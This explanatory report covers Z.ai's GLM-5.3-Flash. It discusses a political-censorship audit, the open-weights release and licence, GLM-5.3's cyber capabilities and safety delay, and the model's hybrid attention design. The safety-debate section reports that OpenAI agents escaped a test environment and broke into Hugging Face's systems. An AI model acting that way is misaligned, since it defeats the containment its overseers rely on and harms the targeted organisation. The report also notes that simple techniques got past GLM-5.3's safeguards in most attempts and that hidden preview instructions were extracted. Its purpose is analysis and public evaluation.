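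Five of the 76 sensitive answers opened in official language. One began by asserting that the Party and the government had always followed a people-centred philosophy of development. CTGT noted that this style is common in the examples Chinese developers use to teach models how to respond, and treated it as another sign of the model's origin. The model refused a prompt about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, then answered it in full on a second attempt with the same settings.

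### Why "six times less censored" misleads

DeepSeek's average gap is about six times Ox Alpha's, so it is tempting to call Ox Alpha six times less censored. CTGT warned against this reading. An invented example with five pairs shows how much an average can hide:

| Subject of the sensitive question | Gap for model A | Gap for model B |
|---|---|---|
| The national leader | 18 | 80 |
| A disputed territory | 15 | 0 |
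| A famine | 17 | 2 |
| A bank failure | 14 | −1 |
| A protest | 16 | −1 |
| **Average** | **16** | **16** |

Models A and B have equal averages, but model A softens every answer a little, while model B answers openly on four subjects and says almost nothing about the fifth, the leader. Model B is therefore better for someone researching the famine, and model A is better for someone writing about the leader.

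Ox Alpha resembles model B. V4 Flash is more like model A, but with much larger gaps, and its gap was positive on 87% of the pairs. Ox Alpha is clearly the more open of the two for a user who asks about many parts of Chinese history, but its lower average doesn't help a user who asks about Xi.

The average also depends on which questions the testers include. If CTGT had added seven more pairs like the seven that Ox Alpha avoided, the model's average would have risen from 7.4 to about 13.5. A short audit that covered only Xinjiang and Taiwan would have found no avoidance.

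### How far to trust the audit

The exact score is less certain than the pattern. If the Liu Xiaobo prompt was one of the seven, counting the full answer instead of the refusal would lower the average by about one point, a seventh of the total. If a model refuses a question half the time, any single run is misleading, but five runs would include both a refusal and an answer about 94% of the time.

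The comparison with V4 Flash on Xi and the Party also rests on few questions, so the test could have missed even a fairly large difference. The judges' scores add some uncertainty too, ranging from 8 to 40 for the Great Leap Forward answer. The reported results don't give separate scores for Chinese and English. CTGT also promotes its own finance models, which it built on American ones, so an independent test would be useful.

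More seriously, CTGT did not test the two models under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues ran V4 Flash from its weights on their own servers, to exclude any filter a provider might add. They couldn't do this with Ox Alpha, because its weights came out two days after CTGT published its results.

Filters can greatly change what users see. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) examined the traffic between five Chinese chat services and a user's browser. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen was asked who leads China and wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with an error message. Filters that checked the user's question were very consistent, but those that checked the answer blocked only 29 queries in all five attempts, out of 349 that they blocked at least once.

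Z.ai was not among the five, but its own service appears to have a filter. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) sent 1,024 Wikipedia passages to several models, and Z.ai's service rejected text containing one about Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The passage also mentioned soliciting prostitutes, a charge Cheng denies, so that may have triggered the filter instead.

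A filter could explain why Ox Alpha avoided a few subjects completely and answered the rest normally, since a filter either blocks an answer or lets it through. It could also explain the inconsistent response on Liu Xiaobo, but so could chance in the model's choice of words. The five answers in official language are harder to attribute to a filter, which would normally return an error or a stock refusal. The instruction to hide the model's origin is an unlikely cause, because the text extracted in DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* concerned only the model's identity.

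### What research on other Chinese models has found

To deal with the repetition problem, Pan and Xu asked most models each of 145 questions in 100 separate conversations. Their study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*, covered four Chinese models and five American ones, from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early GLM model, 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

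The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10% for the American models in that comparison. A test that only counted refusals would miss errors like one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu compared their full set of questions with 30 less sensitive questions about China. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different training text can't explain all of it. They caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the rest. ChatGLM's low refusal rate is consistent with regulation being a cause, because its developers released the version tested before the 2023 rules took effect. But its academic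 origins might also explain the low rate.

CTGT's finding that a GLM model is open about most subjects is therefore plausible, but ChatGLM is three years older than Ox Alpha and too different from it to confirm that finding. Results also vary widely among current Chinese models. The company Interpretic AI asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and an AI judge rated 98 of its 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), from the anoni.net community. Interpretic AI did not name the judge, and it publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed.

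It is hard to generalise about countries from a few models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared four American and four Chinese models on 58 pairs of requests, each with one political request and one other harmful request. The refusal rate for political requests minus the rate for the others was 18.4 percentage points higher in the Chinese group, but 24% of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

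The language of the question matters for American models too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested seven of them, according to a summary in Lantern, a collection of research findings. Each gave answers that were blander or more censored by at least one measure in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. The models could learn this without being told to, because much of the Simplified Chinese text available for training has already passed through censorship.

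### Tests since the release

The weights and CTGT's questions are public, so other researchers can now repeat the audit without a provider's filter. No one appears to have published a repeat yet. A good repeat would involve asking each pair of questions many times, in English and Chinese, and reporting the results for each subject separately. Running the same questions through Z.ai's own service would then show how much a filter adds.

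The closest thing is a different test from October, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI that put hundreds of questions to Chinese and other models. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3-Flash said yes and pointed to extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. That fits CTGT's finding that the model criticises China on many subjects, but it doesn't show how the model answers questions about Xi or the Party's legitimacy.

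Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. They favoured those positions more in Chinese than in English. Running them as coding agents usually reduced both the refusals and the endorsements. In some routine tasks, the models also used official wording, such as terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, which a user could easily pass on without noticing.

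For programmers, a more serious worry would be political context affecting the code itself. The security company Hirundo reported this effect in Qwen3-Coder, according to the anoni.net article. Hirundo had the model write the same small web service many times, changing only the client named in the instructions. Known attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo picked this task from 11 because it showed the clearest difference, and the company publishes a modified model meant to fix the problem. The result can't be assumed to apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, but a team could test that model the same way.

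## Checking whether the open-weights promise was kept

Z.ai promised Bloomberg that it would release the weights, and the press reports mention no commitment about the licence, the training data or anything else. The company kept that promise the same night. A notice on the model's Hugging Face page asked anyone who had downloaded the model before 0:30 on 27 August, Beijing time, to download one corrected file again, so the files were public by then, when it was still 26 August in Europe and America.

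Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of GLM-5.3-Flash by 2 September, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian company Noze. That was almost five times the number for the larger GLM-5.3 model, whose weights came out two days after those of Flash, under a different licence.

### What the MIT License allows

Laurent (2026), in *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*, found that the model's licence file contains the unmodified MIT licence. This lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the model for any purpose, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with any copies they pass on. Z.ai gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

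A company could therefore download GLM-5.3-Flash, train it further on its own documents and sell the result under another name, without paying Z.ai or publishing its changes. The company Writer could build its Palmyra X6 on GLM-5.2 under the same terms, because that model also has an MIT licence. The licence has no clause letting Z.ai withdraw permission, so stricter terms for a later version would not affect copies people already have.

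The licence doesn't mention patents, and Z.ai can't use it to grant rights that belong to other people, such as those who wrote the model's training text. Export controls and privacy law still apply to anyone who uses the model.

### What Z.ai published and what it kept back

Some headlines said Z.ai had "open-sourced" the model. In ordinary software, open source means anyone can read and edit the programmers' code and rebuild the program from it. Weights instead come from training. People can change them by training the model further, but from the weights alone they can't tell which texts taught the model a particular habit or repeat the training from the start.

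The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, therefore asks for more than weights. Its definition for AI also requires the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. GLM-5.3-Flash falls short of this standard:

| Part | Did Z.ai publish it? |
|---|---|
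| Weights of the finished model | Yes |
| Tokenizer, configuration and chat template | Yes |
| Instructions for running the model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning software | Yes, as a separate project called slime |
| Full training code and settings | Apparently not |
| Training data | No |
| Base model | Apparently not |
| Technical report | Only an older one, about GLM-5 |

NVIDIA, which offers its own package of the model, lists the methods of collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed". The older technical report is little help because it describes the training of a different base model, and Z.ai trained a new one for GLM-5.3-Flash. A contributor to the model's Hugging Face page also pointed out that the report dates from February and contains no results for GLM-5.3-Flash.

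A base model is a model that has completed the first and largest stage of training but hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions and use tools. Z.ai published the base models of GLM-4.5 in 2025. But its code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), listed only finished models shortly before the August release, and no base version of GLM-5.3-Flash seems to have followed. Researchers could ask the base and finished versions about Xi Jinping to find out whether the model's avoidance of the subject began in the first stage of training or later.

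None of this breaks the promise, which was only about weights. It does limit what outsiders can learn from them.

### Five checks on a promised release

The same steps work for any developer that promises to publish an anonymous model:

1. **Official account.** Follow the link in the developer's own announcement instead of searching for the model's name. Z.ai's post led to its established Hugging Face account, zai-org. A search for "Ox Alpha" could have led to the unrelated model of 800 billion weights that used the name.

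2. **Complete files.** A large model comes in many files, with an index that lists which file holds which weights. Every file in the index should be there, and the total size should make sense. GLM-5.3-Flash has about 321 billion weights at roughly one byte each, so a full download is a little over 320 gigabytes. NVIDIA's package is only 181 gigabytes because it stores the weights in a more compact form.

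3. **Licence text.** Read the licence file itself, because a copy from another source can have other terms. NVIDIA's package comes under the company's own Open Model Agreement, with the MIT License listed as additional information.

4. **Working code.** Load the model and try each advertised feature, including images and tool calls. A release can contain all the weights and still fail at this step.

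5. **Matching behaviour.** Repeat the tests that people ran during the preview and compare the results.

GLM-5.3-Flash passed the fourth check after some early trouble. In the first days, users on its Hugging Face page reported crashes in vLLM, a popular program for running models. Z.ai also had to correct the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. One version had removed support for images, and a user asked whether Z.ai planned to publish the vision part later. The reply was that the change had been a mistake and that the current version supported images.

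Outsiders soon had other ways to run the model. In *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, vcruz305 converted it for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on a wide range of computers. A conversion like this needs the actual weights, so it is a useful sign that Z.ai released them.

### Why a match with the preview is hard to prove

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3-Flash is the model it previewed as Ox Alpha, and the available evidence is consistent with that. The two have the same limits and features, and almost the same score on DeepSWE. But the community's score for Ox Alpha had a margin of error of more than eight points either way, so a slightly better or worse checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) would have fitted just as well. Z.ai could have trained the model for a few more days before releasing it without outsiders noticing.

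Comparing individual answers doesn't help much, because a model's output is partly random. Even with the randomness turned off, the answers could differ, because Z.ai placed a hidden instruction before every request during the preview, and changing the start of a prompt can change the whole answer. A tester could add the same instruction, but only if the text that DEJAN extracted was complete.

Z.ai also ran the preview with quantised numbers, which use fewer bits to save memory and time. This rounding slightly changes the score of each possible next token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can put the other one ahead, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Suppose this happens at one token in every 1,000. The chance that an answer of 2,000 tokens stays the same is then:

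0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14

So even with identical weights and no randomness, about six answers in seven would differ somewhere.

A better test is Parikh's method of comparing how often a model gives each short answer. This requires a large set of Ox Alpha's answers from August, since nobody can collect more now. CTGT's political questions would also be useful, because Ox Alpha's pattern of avoidance was unusual. If GLM-5.3-Flash avoided the same seven subjects, that would be good evidence of a match. If it didn't, Z.ai could have released a different checkpoint or run a filter on its servers during the preview.

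After the release, one user noticed that the model's reasoning text arrived through OpenRouter with many stray line-break codes, which the user had not seen with Ox Alpha. The user thought this was a bug in Z.ai's online service, which seems more likely than a change in the weights.

Developers could make the comparison easier by publishing a hash of the weight files when a preview starts. After the release, anyone could hash the released files and check that they match. Users would still have to trust that the servers had been running those files. For most people, tests of the released model matter more than whether it exactly matches the preview, because they cover the version people can use now.

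### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

However, Z.ai held back the weights of the larger GLM-5.3 for a safety review. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so the whole gain came from later training.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in code (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
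| ExploitBench | Progress in attacking hardened software (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit tasks solved out of 869, longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai published these figures itself. Noze notes that Z.ai did not run GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, so the gap in the last row is approximate.

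ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that only trusted partners had access to the weights or the model's full release during the delay. Meanwhile, Z.ai offered OpenVuln, a service that used GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Laurent reports that a research collaboration using the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Project maintainers can fix such flaws before an attacker finds them.

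Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch, according to a 29 August Ifeng report. Noze gives the date as 25 August, which is probably too early, because The Next Web still expected the release on Friday the 28th when it covered the Ox Alpha announcement. Z.ai may have created the page on the 25th and opened it to the public three days later.

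The licence was also new. It follows the MIT text closely but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into their own products, or to those that only pass requests to another host, as OpenRouter does.

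For nearly everyone else, the licence works like MIT. The condition mainly affects giants such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It does little to prevent misuse, because criminals and careless small hosts fall below the threshold of $10 billion a year. It may give Z.ai some bargaining power over the largest cloud companies. Noze points out that the condition also keeps the licence outside the usual definition of open source, because some companies need Z.ai's approval to use the software.

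### Whether GLM-5.3-Flash had a similar review

Z.ai does not appear to have announced a safety review for GLM-5.3-Flash. It released the weights within hours of saying the model was its own, and its licence lets a cloud company of any size host the model without asking permission. The results chart on the model's Hugging Face page covers six tests of coding, office work and academic knowledge, but none of hacking.

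The anonymous preview may have served as a kind of review, since Z.ai could have used the stored prompts to see whether people were trying to misuse the model. But six days of ordinary programming would not reliably reveal what a skilled attacker could do.

Z.ai may also have tested the model privately, or decided that a smaller model was less dangerous. The latter would be a reasonable guess but not a safe assumption, because GLM-5.3-Flash did about as well as GLM-5.3 in Cuadron and Gupta's long series of code changes, and Z.ai had just learned from GLM-5.3 that hacking ability can grow faster than planned. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym would be a much better way to judge the danger than going by its size.

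### The dispute over releasing capable models

The main argument against publishing a capable model's weights is that the developer can't take them back and other people can remove the model's safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 three days after it was made and warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern doesn't depend on Brockman's motives.

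Anthropic, another competitor, tested the released GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison slightly favours closed models, because their developers can also screen requests on their own servers, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded copy. Even so, the result suggests that Z.ai's two weeks of work had not made the built-in safeguards very strong.

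The claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable has support from the US government as well as from competitors. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

Both sides of the dispute can cite the same incident. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's systems for help defending itself, their guardrails blocked the requests, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

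The refusal illustrates a difficulty for closed models. A defender who wants to understand an attack has to show the model malicious code and ask how it works, and an attacker might ask the same thing. With an open model, a company can do this work on its own computers without a provider's approval in an emergency. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because its business depends on people sharing models.

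George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, which advised OpenAI after the break-in, called the incident "a watershed moment for security". The attacking agents ran on closed models, so the incident is more a reason to worry about capable agents in general than a reason to object to open weights.

Vetted access is one alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Defenders can therefore benefit a great deal without public weights. But the developer decides who qualifies, and may leave out small organisations or those in countries it doesn't serve.

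#### How serious the threat is

Rishi Jha, an AI researcher at Cornell, was less worried than Kurtz. Jha told the New York Times that the Cornell research group had seen this kind of behaviour since GPT-4o in 2024, and that cyberattacks had not risen significantly since then. Jha spoke in August, before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so that record can't show what attackers would do with a stronger open model. Later misuse may also be hard to trace, because a downloaded model runs on the attacker's own machines and leaves no record with a provider.

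Another seemingly reassuring result, from a July test of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, was out of date by the time Z.ai released the weights. American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 scored about 32% on the benchmark overall, but GLM-5.3 scored 54% a month later.

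Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, told the newspaper that open models "have a very important part to play" and that AI would eventually build defences strong enough to improve the situation. This could well be true of software whose owners install fixes promptly. But many organisations take months, and an attacker with a new model can use the old flaws in the meantime.

The time between the first closed model with a given ability and the first open one therefore matters a great deal to defenders. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders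 only a little more time.

#### Inspection and independence

Open weights also have advantages outside security. Researchers can repeat a test on the same version years later, and publish what they find without risking their access. A company that runs its own copy of GLM-5.3-Flash can't suddenly lose the model, as users of the free listing did.

The Next Web notes that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has argued that the most advanced AI should stay open to everyone. GLM-5.3-Flash fits that position better than GLM-5.3 does. Z.ai could still remove its download page, but users who save a copy of the files and the licence can be sure of keeping access.

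## How the model is built to handle long inputs cheaply

An ordinary model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so an input of a million tokens would take a great deal of computation. The released files show that GLM-5.3-Flash skips most of these comparisons and uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

### What a million tokens cost in ordinary attention

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention lets a model connect a function call on line 9,000 of a program with the function's definition on line 12.

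For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at this point, the key works as a label that later queries can match, and the value is the information itself. For token t, the layer compares the query with the key of each token s so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

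w_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

o_t = Σ_s w_ts v_s

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, and d is the length of a key.

An input of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 34 million for 8,192 tokens and 550 billion for 1,048,576, so an input 128 times as long needs about 16,000 times as many. Every layer repeats these comparisons in several parallel units called heads.

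Memory grows as well, though only in proportion to the length. To avoid recomputing old keys and values, the model stores them in its KV cache. Each token adds this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI on a budget, calculates the cache's memory use for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. With 48 layers, 4 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the cache grows by 98,304 bytes per token. At 1,048,576 tokens, the cache for one conversation would take up 103 gigabytes, compared with roughly 60 gigabytes for the model's weights at the same precision.

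### Using 18 billion of 320 billion weights

GLM-5.3-Flash reduces the cost of the feed-forward networks with a mixture of experts. Most layers contain 288 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the eight with the highest scores run, along with one shared expert that processes every token. If x is the token's vector, E_i(x) the output of expert i and g_i a weight based on its score, the result is:

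y = E_shared(x) + Σ_i g_i E_i(x), for the eight chosen experts

The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward network instead, according to the description of a miniature copy of the model on FriendliAI, a hosting service.

The model uses 18 billion of its 320 billion weights for each token, or 5.6%. The 8 of 288 experts chosen for each token are only 2.8% of the experts, but every token also passes through the attention layers and the shared experts. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight, so each token takes about 36 billion operations, compared with 640 billion if every weight were used.

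Z.ai compares the model with an earlier one that had 355 billion weights, 32 billion of them active, and 92 layers. These weight counts match those given for GLM-4.5 in Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5. GLM-5.3-Flash has nearly as many weights in total, but just over half as many active weights and only 45 layers. Having fewer layers also shortens the wait for each token, because a token must pass through the layers one after another.

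The unused experts still have to be in memory, since the next token may be routed to them. A mixture of experts also doesn't make attention more efficient, so Z.ai changed the attention design separately.

### Linear attention keeps a running summary

In 34 of the 45 layers, Z.ai replaced ordinary attention with linear attention. The simplest version leaves out the exponential and the division, so that the weight is just the match between query and key:

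o_t = Σ_s (q_t · k_s) v_s

The same query now appears in every term, so the layer can add up the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Here k_t v_tᵀ is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value, and S_t is the sum of these tables so far. After updating S, the layer can discard the key and value. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) describes S as a fixed-size state that replaces the per-token cache. Updating and reading S takes as much work at the millionth token as at the tenth.

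However, simply adding each new entry to the record mixes old values with new ones. Suppose a settings file gives a timeout of 30 seconds and a later edit changes it to 60. If each value were represented by a single number and both entries had the same key, a lookup would return their sum, 90, instead of 60.

GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a method from Moonshot's Kimi Linear model that can overwrite old entries:

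S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The numbers in α_t control how much of each part of the old state survives. The update rate β_t controls how far the new value replaces whatever the state held under the same key (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged). If keys have length 1 and nothing fades, looking up the key after the update returns:

(1 − β) × old value + β × new value

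The timeout is correctly 60 when β is 1, but 45 when β is 0.5. The model computes α and β from the input, so it can learn during training when to overwrite stored information and when to keep it.

Even so, a state of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a million tokens. It tracks the current topic or the function the model is editing well, but it may lose an exact password length or line number from much earlier.

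### Sparse attention looks up exact tokens

The other 11 layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token but read only a few of them. They use DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which adds a small component called an indexer. For each new token, the layer does the following:

1. The indexer computes a short index key for the token and stores it for later.

2. It compares the token's index queries with the index keys of earlier tokens.

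3. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

4. It runs ordinary attention on those tokens alone.

In DeepSeek's formula, the score of an earlier token s adds up the results from several small heads h:

I_ts = Σ_h w_th × max(0, a_th · b_s)

Here a_th is an index query, b_s is an index key, and w_th is the weight of that head for the current token.

Raschka, an AI researcher who writes about model design, explains that DeepSeek's code keeps 2,048 tokens. With the same setting, the model would use one in 512 earlier tokens when processing the last token of a full million-token input. The actual saving is much smaller, partly because the indexer also requires computation. Z.ai's GLM-5 report says DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 on long inputs.

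These layers also make each entry smaller through multi-head latent attention (MLA). The cache holds one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values for every head, and the layer expands the vector when needed. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Moonshot's Kimi models, with a vector of 576 numbers. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 512, according to the guide for SGLang, another program for running models.

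### IndexPool shortens the search

The indexer is the one part of sparse attention whose compute still grows quadratically with input length, because it compares each new token with all earlier ones. Each comparison takes little compute, but a million-token input needs 550 billion of them per index head.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 reduce this cost by running the indexer in one layer and reusing its selection in the next three, a method called IndexShare. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai introduced IndexPool, which merges each group of four neighbouring index keys into a weighted average:

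B_j = c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + c_3 b_3 + c_4 b_4

The indexer then searches 262,144 merged keys instead of 1,048,576 separate ones at the end of a full window. The index keys also take up a quarter of the memory. Merging reduces the number of comparisons, but that number still grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the search computation.

IndexPool shrinks only the index. The main attention still reads a separate compressed vector for each token, so once the search has found the right group, the layer can distinguish the four tokens in it.

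### Why the model combines the two

The model has about three linear attention layers for every sparse attention layer, so most of its layers don't need a cache that grows with the input. Linear attention uses fewer resources but loses details from earlier in the input. The sparse layers have to store and search exact entries, which lets the model retrieve a particular line of code.

According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Moonshot's researchers chose the same three-to-one ratio for Kimi Linear because they found it gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency. But Kimi Linear combined KDA with full attention. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls Z.ai's version a "super hybrid" because both of its components are efficient. In February, *HySparse* (2026) noted that researchers had still not fully explored hybrids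 with this kind of sparse attention.

Z.ai itself had been doubtful about linear attention. In an experiment that the GLM-5 report describes, its researchers took an older 9-billion-weight model and converted half of the layers to Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of KDA. They then trained the model on another 190 billion tokens and tested it at 128,000 tokens:

| Version of the 9-billion-weight model | RULER (finding and using details) | RepoQA (finding a function in code) |
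|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Half Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Half simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 58.5 |

DSA did much better in a separate experiment. After full training, a different small GLM model with DSA scored only 0.35 points lower than before on RULER at the same length. The researchers preferred DSA for GLM-5. Six months later, Z.ai released a model in which three-quarters of the layers were linear.

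This is less contradictory than it seems, because the early experiment converted a finished model, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash from scratch with its new design. KDA also controls fading more finely than Gated DeltaNet. But Z.ai has apparently not published a comparison showing how much accuracy the new model loses by using linear layers.

Other developers have since made similar choices. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, as combining KDA and DSA. Raschka's description of Z.ai's own GLM-5.4, from the same month, includes no linear layers. The model's size and other details suggest that it builds on the older GLM-5 design, so the lack of linear layers is probably weak evidence of how well the hybrid worked.

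### Which savings outsiders have confirmed

Z.ai says GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.0 times less attention compute than GLM-5.3 and has a KV cache 4.4 times smaller. The compute figure is per head and per layer, and the cache figure is an average per layer, with two bytes per number. Counting this way makes models of different sizes comparable, but it leaves out the further saving from GLM-5.3-Flash having 45 layers instead of 78.

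The basic design is easy to confirm because other people had to reproduce it in software to run the model. The vLLM guide lists the same 45 layers and 288 experts. HelixML's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000, Part 1* (2026), an account of running the model on the company's own server, also reports 34 KDA layers and 11 sparse ones.

The cache saving also has good independent support. This table shows Raschka's estimates of the cache size per token, and the last column divides them by the number of layers. The table uses GLM-5.2 in place of GLM-5.3 because both have the same base model.

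| Model | Layers | Cache per token (KiB) | Average per layer (KiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78, all sparse | 93 | 1.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA, 24 full attention | 27 | 0.29 |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | **34 KDA, 11 sparse** | **11.7** | **0.26** |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43, mostly compressed attention | 6.7 | 0.16 |

By this count, GLM-5.3-Flash's cache is 8 times smaller than GLM-5.2's overall and 4.6 times smaller per layer, close to Z.ai's figure of 4.4. The estimate for GLM-5.3-Flash is exactly what 11 layers would need if each stored 512 numbers per token plus a quarter of a 128-number index key. Z.ai says the model's cache per layer is slightly larger than Kimi K3's, but by these estimates it is slightly smaller, so the two counts must differ in some detail.

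HelixML reports that the cache on a working server held just over 3 million tokens in 20.8 GiB on each graphics processor, or about 7.4 kilobytes per token. The server stored the cache at one byte per number, and 7.4 kilobytes is a little more than the 6 or so that Raschka's estimate implies at that precision.

These figures exclude the fixed state of the linear layers, which is large. HelixML's server reserved about 18.7 GiB on each of four processors for 543 states, or roughly 140 MiB per state across all four. If the 34 linear layers had stored tokens the way the sparse layers do, they would have used that much memory after about 4,000 tokens. The design therefore saves memory only on inputs longer than that, and it saves a great deal on long agent sessions.

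The factor of 3.0 for computing has less support, since no outsider seems to have measured it. One user who ran the model on two older NVIDIA cards reported that it wrote no more slowly with 200,000 tokens in the context. The design should have this effect, but the user's CPU was running many of the experts, which limited the speed to about 18 tokens a second and could have hidden an increase in the computing needed for attention.

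### What sparse selection can miss

A sparse layer can use only the text its indexer selects, so it can miss an early instruction that still applies. For example, a programmer might tell an agent at the start of a long session never to change the billing code. Hours later, when the agent is fixing a date function that the billing code also uses, that instruction may score lower than thousands of more recent lines about dates, and the sparse layers would then skip it.

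Some tasks also need more tokens than the layer can select. If an agent has to list every use of a function across 50,000 lines, the relevant passages may add up to far more than 2,048 tokens. The model makes a new selection for each token it writes, so it can collect the passages gradually, but it is safer for the agent to run an ordinary text search for a task like this.

IndexPool adds another way to miss a relevant token, because it scores tokens in groups. Suppose one token in a group would score 8 alone and its three neighbours 0, while all four tokens in another group would score 3. With equal weights, the first group scores 2 and the second scores 3, so the second ranks higher even though the first contains the best match. Unequal weights can help. For example, a weight of 0.7 on the important token would raise the first group's score to 5.6. But the model has to merge the keys before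 it has information about which ones will be relevant to a later token.

The GLM-5 report calls DSA "lossless by construction". This is true in that a skipped token stays in the cache, where a later step can select it, but the current step can't use it. The report's results at 128,000 tokens are mixed. After the switch to DSA, the GLM-5 base model's score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages. A fact that matters only in light of another is plausibly harder for an indexer to find, though a single three-point drop is weak evidence.

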